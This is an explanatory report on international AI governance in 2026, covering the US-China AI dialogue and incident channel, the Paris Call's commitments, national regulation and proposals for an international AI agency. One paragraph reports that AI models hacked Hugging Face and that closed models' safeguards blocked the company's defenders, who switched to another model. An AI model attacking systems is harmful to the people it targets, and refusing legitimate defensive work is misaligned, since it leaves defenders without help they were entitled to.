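A forum that includes every member of the United Nations could still leave out Taiwan, which isn't a member but has the factories that make most of the leading AI chips. The Netherlands is also important, even though it has no leading AI developer, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

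### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

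Trump took a different position in public, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Late the next day, his government announced a dialogue and an incident channel with China.

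This agreement exists in writing. The White House recorded the visit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's passage on AI alongside the Chinese State Council's. The two texts match closely, but the White House reported an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese text still calls it AI.

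Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency didn't mention a military agreement in its account of the meeting (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

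| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A dialogue on "SI", with the next exchange by November 2026 | A dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September) | Both sides agreed to create one | Both sides agreed to create one |
| Human control (November) | The leaders agreed that humans should take part in all military decisions that use AI | Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control |

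Xi's statement is broader than Bessent's, but it describes what Xi wants, not what both leaders accepted. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone wrote the rules of engagement months earlier. Xi and then-President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that agreement to all military decisions would be a large step, and compliance would be much harder to verify.

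### How an incident channel could help

An incident channel can be useful even if the two countries never agree to limit anything. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally shuts down part of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials think there is a 60% chance it was an attack, and they will retaliate if they consider an attack more likely than not. American officials call to say it was an accident.

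If the Americans would make the same call after a real attack, the call tells China nothing, and the probability stays at 60%. But suppose they always report accidents and would falsely claim one after only half of all attacks. The probability of an attack, given the call, is then

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4} \approx 43\%$$

and China holds back. A call would be more convincing if it came before China had noticed the damage, because an attacker would be giving up its surprise. Technical records that Chinese engineers could check would help too.

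Both countries gain from preventing a war over an accident, so for this kind of incident the channel mainly has to solve a coordination problem. It is harder to see why either would report that it had nearly lost control of a model in its own laboratory. The warning might help the other side avoid the same mistake, but it would also reveal how advanced the model was, the same difficulty as in Ding's model of safety warnings. Berkowitz reports that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Agreeing on a list of reportable incidents, with a deadline for reporting each, would therefore be a good first task for the dialogue. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the countries also agreed in September to speed up work on communications in a military crisis, which could easily overlap with an AI emergency.

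The larger dispute is over chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi wants the United States to loosen its export controls, and that the Shenzhen meeting left the question open. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) explains that new American restrictions on AI chips have added to the strain. So far the two countries have agreed to talk about accidents, but they still compete over the chips that determine who leads.

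### The Paris Call

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, President Macron brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), contains six countries and ten companies:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
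- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

The call stayed open for more signatures. A day later, the Dutch government's list (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but no longer included Sakana AI. More leaders had signed by the Bridgetown summit two weeks later.

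Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta were missing from the first list of signatories. Bessent joined the discussion, but the US government didn't sign. The call therefore lacks the two governments that could do most to restrain frontier developers, though two of the most important developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it.

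| Promise | Limit in the text | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings | Yes, once the repository exists |
| Developers support independent testing of their models | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Only partly, because the text doesn't define "appropriate" |
| Developers can shut down models, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" | Only with access to the company |
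| Share information about serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of doing this | No, because nobody has a definite duty |
| Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Concerns must have reasonable grounds | Yes, since employees have to know about a channel to use it |

The standard format and the repository are the most promising parts because they mainly require coordination, and the signatories want to build on the existing network of government testing institutes. The shutdown promise covers models that a company uses internally, which a rule about public releases would miss. But companies only promise to have a way to stop a model, and the text doesn't specify when they must use it. A developer also can't shut down an open-weight model on somebody else's computer.

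The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This could require a lot in countries with strict standards but little elsewhere. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the requirements depend largely on the United States, which hasn't signed. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak. It sets no deadlines, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

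The published versions of the call differ on verification. In the Canadian version, the signatories want immediate results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add verification to that list. The difference may not matter much in a text that provides for no inspectors, but a treaty would have to resolve it.

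Half of the first ten companies to join the new call had already signed the Seoul commitments. One of them, Mistral, still had no published safety framework in June 2026, but it could join without first fulfilling its earlier commitment to publish one. To make signatures more meaningful, a forum could ask companies to report on their previous commitments before they sign new ones.

### Could each country regulate its own developers?

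If the United States and China each regulated their own companies well, most frontier developers would be under enforceable rules without any treaty. A government can fine a company, inspect it or block a release, none of which a summit can do. In 2026 the US government arranged access to leading models before their release, and it delayed the release of one Anthropic model.

Belfield describes how this kind of regulation could develop. Companies would first tell the government about a planned training run, and later submit a risk assessment before starting it. They would protect the model's weights and report on how they used large data centres. Independent testers would then examine the finished model, and the regulator could delay its release until the company fixed any problems. A company that refused to cooperate could lose access to the chips it needed for the next model.

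National regulation doesn't depend on foreign governments keeping their commitments. It also gives diplomats something to offer, since a government that can already stop a release can credibly promise to do so. But it leaves three problems.

**Fear of losing ground.** Suppose a testing rule costs American developers 5 and prevents harm worth 20 worldwide, 30% of which would fall on the United States. The country avoids harm worth 6, more than the rule costs, so it benefits from adopting the rule even if no one else does. A stricter version costs another 4 and prevents another 10 of harm. The world would gain 6 after costs, but the United States would avoid only 3 of the extra harm, so it doesn't adopt the stricter version. Countries regulating alone can therefore provide some safety, but less than would be best for the world as a whole. The shortfall grows if officials also count a rival's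 progress as a loss. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again, so competition doesn't rule out all restraint, though a company is more likely to slow down for a week than for a year.

National rules may also be incompatible. If ten governments each took two weeks to test a model, one after another, the release would take 20 weeks. Companies might skip the smaller markets or lobby for weaker tests everywhere. Governments could avoid this by accepting one another's results, but they would first need to agree on what a good test is and trust the tester. A government that sees a model early may learn about software vulnerabilities before anyone else, and its rivals will suspect it of exploiting them.

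The third problem is that harm crosses borders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. Delangue told the Security Council that when his team tried to defend the company with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Regulators in Washington might restrict the attacking model, and regulators in Beijing might decide whether foreigners can download the defending one, but neither could do both. Testing before release wouldn't catch every such case, since a model can cause damage while its developer is still testing it, or after someone changes it.

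National regulation and international forums are therefore better used together. Governments can make binding rules for the companies they control and use forums for what those rules can't cover.

### Combining a small group with a large one

Velasco and colleagues propose dividing the AI summits into two tracks. In the first, a core group would work on governing advanced AI. Countries could qualify through their AI capabilities, experts or regulations, or because they have authority over a leading developer. Leading companies would also take part, or attend as observers if only countries could be members. In the second track, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

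This would have protected frontier safety from the shift in subject between Bletchley and New Delhi, because a host could have added topics to the second track without removing frontier safety from the first. But the core countries would choose the hosts, and a committee drawn from them would run the summits. Everyone else could attend and speak, but would have little power over decisions about a risk they share. The core group could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons and answering questions from the wider group before adopting a text.

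The entry criteria are also loose. A country with a new AI law but no major developer might qualify, and few governments like being left out of the core group. If the first track grew to 60 members, it would lose the advantages of being small. A narrower test would be whether an agreement on the subject could work without that country.

Belfield's design borrows from nuclear governance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and five that already had them promise to work towards disarmament. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would likewise share the benefits of AI and check that each member regulates frontier development properly. A second agreement would allow only countries with a certified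 system to import the most advanced chips.

Under Belfield's proposal, many countries would have a reason to join because certification would give them access to chips. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way, by making it expensive to stay out. Inspectors would still need to visit only the few countries with very large data centres. Belfield suggests starting with a registry that gives each chip its own number, then adding random checks and security features inside the chips.

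Withholding chips is a weak way to influence China. It works only if a country expects to receive chips when it complies, and the United States already restricts chips to China because the two compete militarily and economically. China would have little reason to accept inspections unless they led to better access to chips, and the United States would have to decide whether the inspections were worth strengthening a competitor. The longer the restrictions last, the more reason China has to build its own chip industry, which would make a later threat to withhold chips less effective.

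A treaty can have many members and still not bind every state that builds the weapons it covers. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

Belfield expected these institutions to take years or decades to build, and some of their foundations have weakened since he wrote in 2024. He wanted the agency to grow out of the network of safety institutes and the AI summits, and he thought the summits would be held every six to twelve months. The network now focuses on measurement, and the next summit comes 16 months after the last. He also assumed that AI progress would keep depending on very large amounts of computing power. If developers learned to train dangerous models with much less, controlling chips would offer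 weaker protection.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a more gradual route to the Security Council. Countries would begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally a global alert system. The United States and China have started with a version of the alert system. That is reasonable because an alert channel needs less trust than inspections, but it won't show either country whether the other is keeping a promise of restraint.

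### Too many forums?

In November 2026 alone, officials working on AI could follow the Wuzhen summit, the Paris meeting, the Shenzhen talks and the Bridgetown safety summit. The UN Dialogue, WAICO, the network of testing institutes and the main summit series continue alongside them.

If eight forums each take three weeks of an official's time a year, including preparation and travel, attending them all takes 24 weeks. A large government can hire another person, but a ministry with three AI specialists loses about a sixth of their combined working time. Overlapping forums can therefore exclude poor countries from meetings that are formally open to them.

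Another drawback is that states can choose the forum that suits them, which political scientists call forum shopping. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel and stayed out of the Paris Call, but it negotiates directly with China. China also stayed out of the Paris Call, but it supports the UN process and founded its own organisation. Each government can point to the meetings it attends as proof that it cooperates. Forums with few requirements then keep growing, while stricter ones may lose the members they need most. Companies can also choose between forums, as Google and Meta did when they signed in Seoul but not in Paris.

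Several forums can still be better than one. The UN's panel and Dialogue are not allowed to deal with military AI, so Trump and Xi would have had to discuss it somewhere else. If safety drops off one forum's agenda, as it largely did at the New Delhi summit, another forum can continue the work. Rivals can also try a small agreement between themselves without waiting for 193 countries. The overlap does the most harm when forums produce competing answers to a question that needs a single answer, such as how to classify an incident.

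Velasco and colleagues recommend that the summits share information with the UN, coordinate schedules with it, and work regularly with the testing institutes. They could try this in 2027, when the UN Dialogue meets in New York in May and the next AI summit meets in Geneva in June. Britain, which chairs the G20 that year, wants to bring international AI standards to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 is small enough to negotiate in detail and includes both the United States and China. If the New York meeting agreed on one format for incident reports, governments could adopt it in Geneva and at the G20, and use those meetings to decide who has to file the reports.
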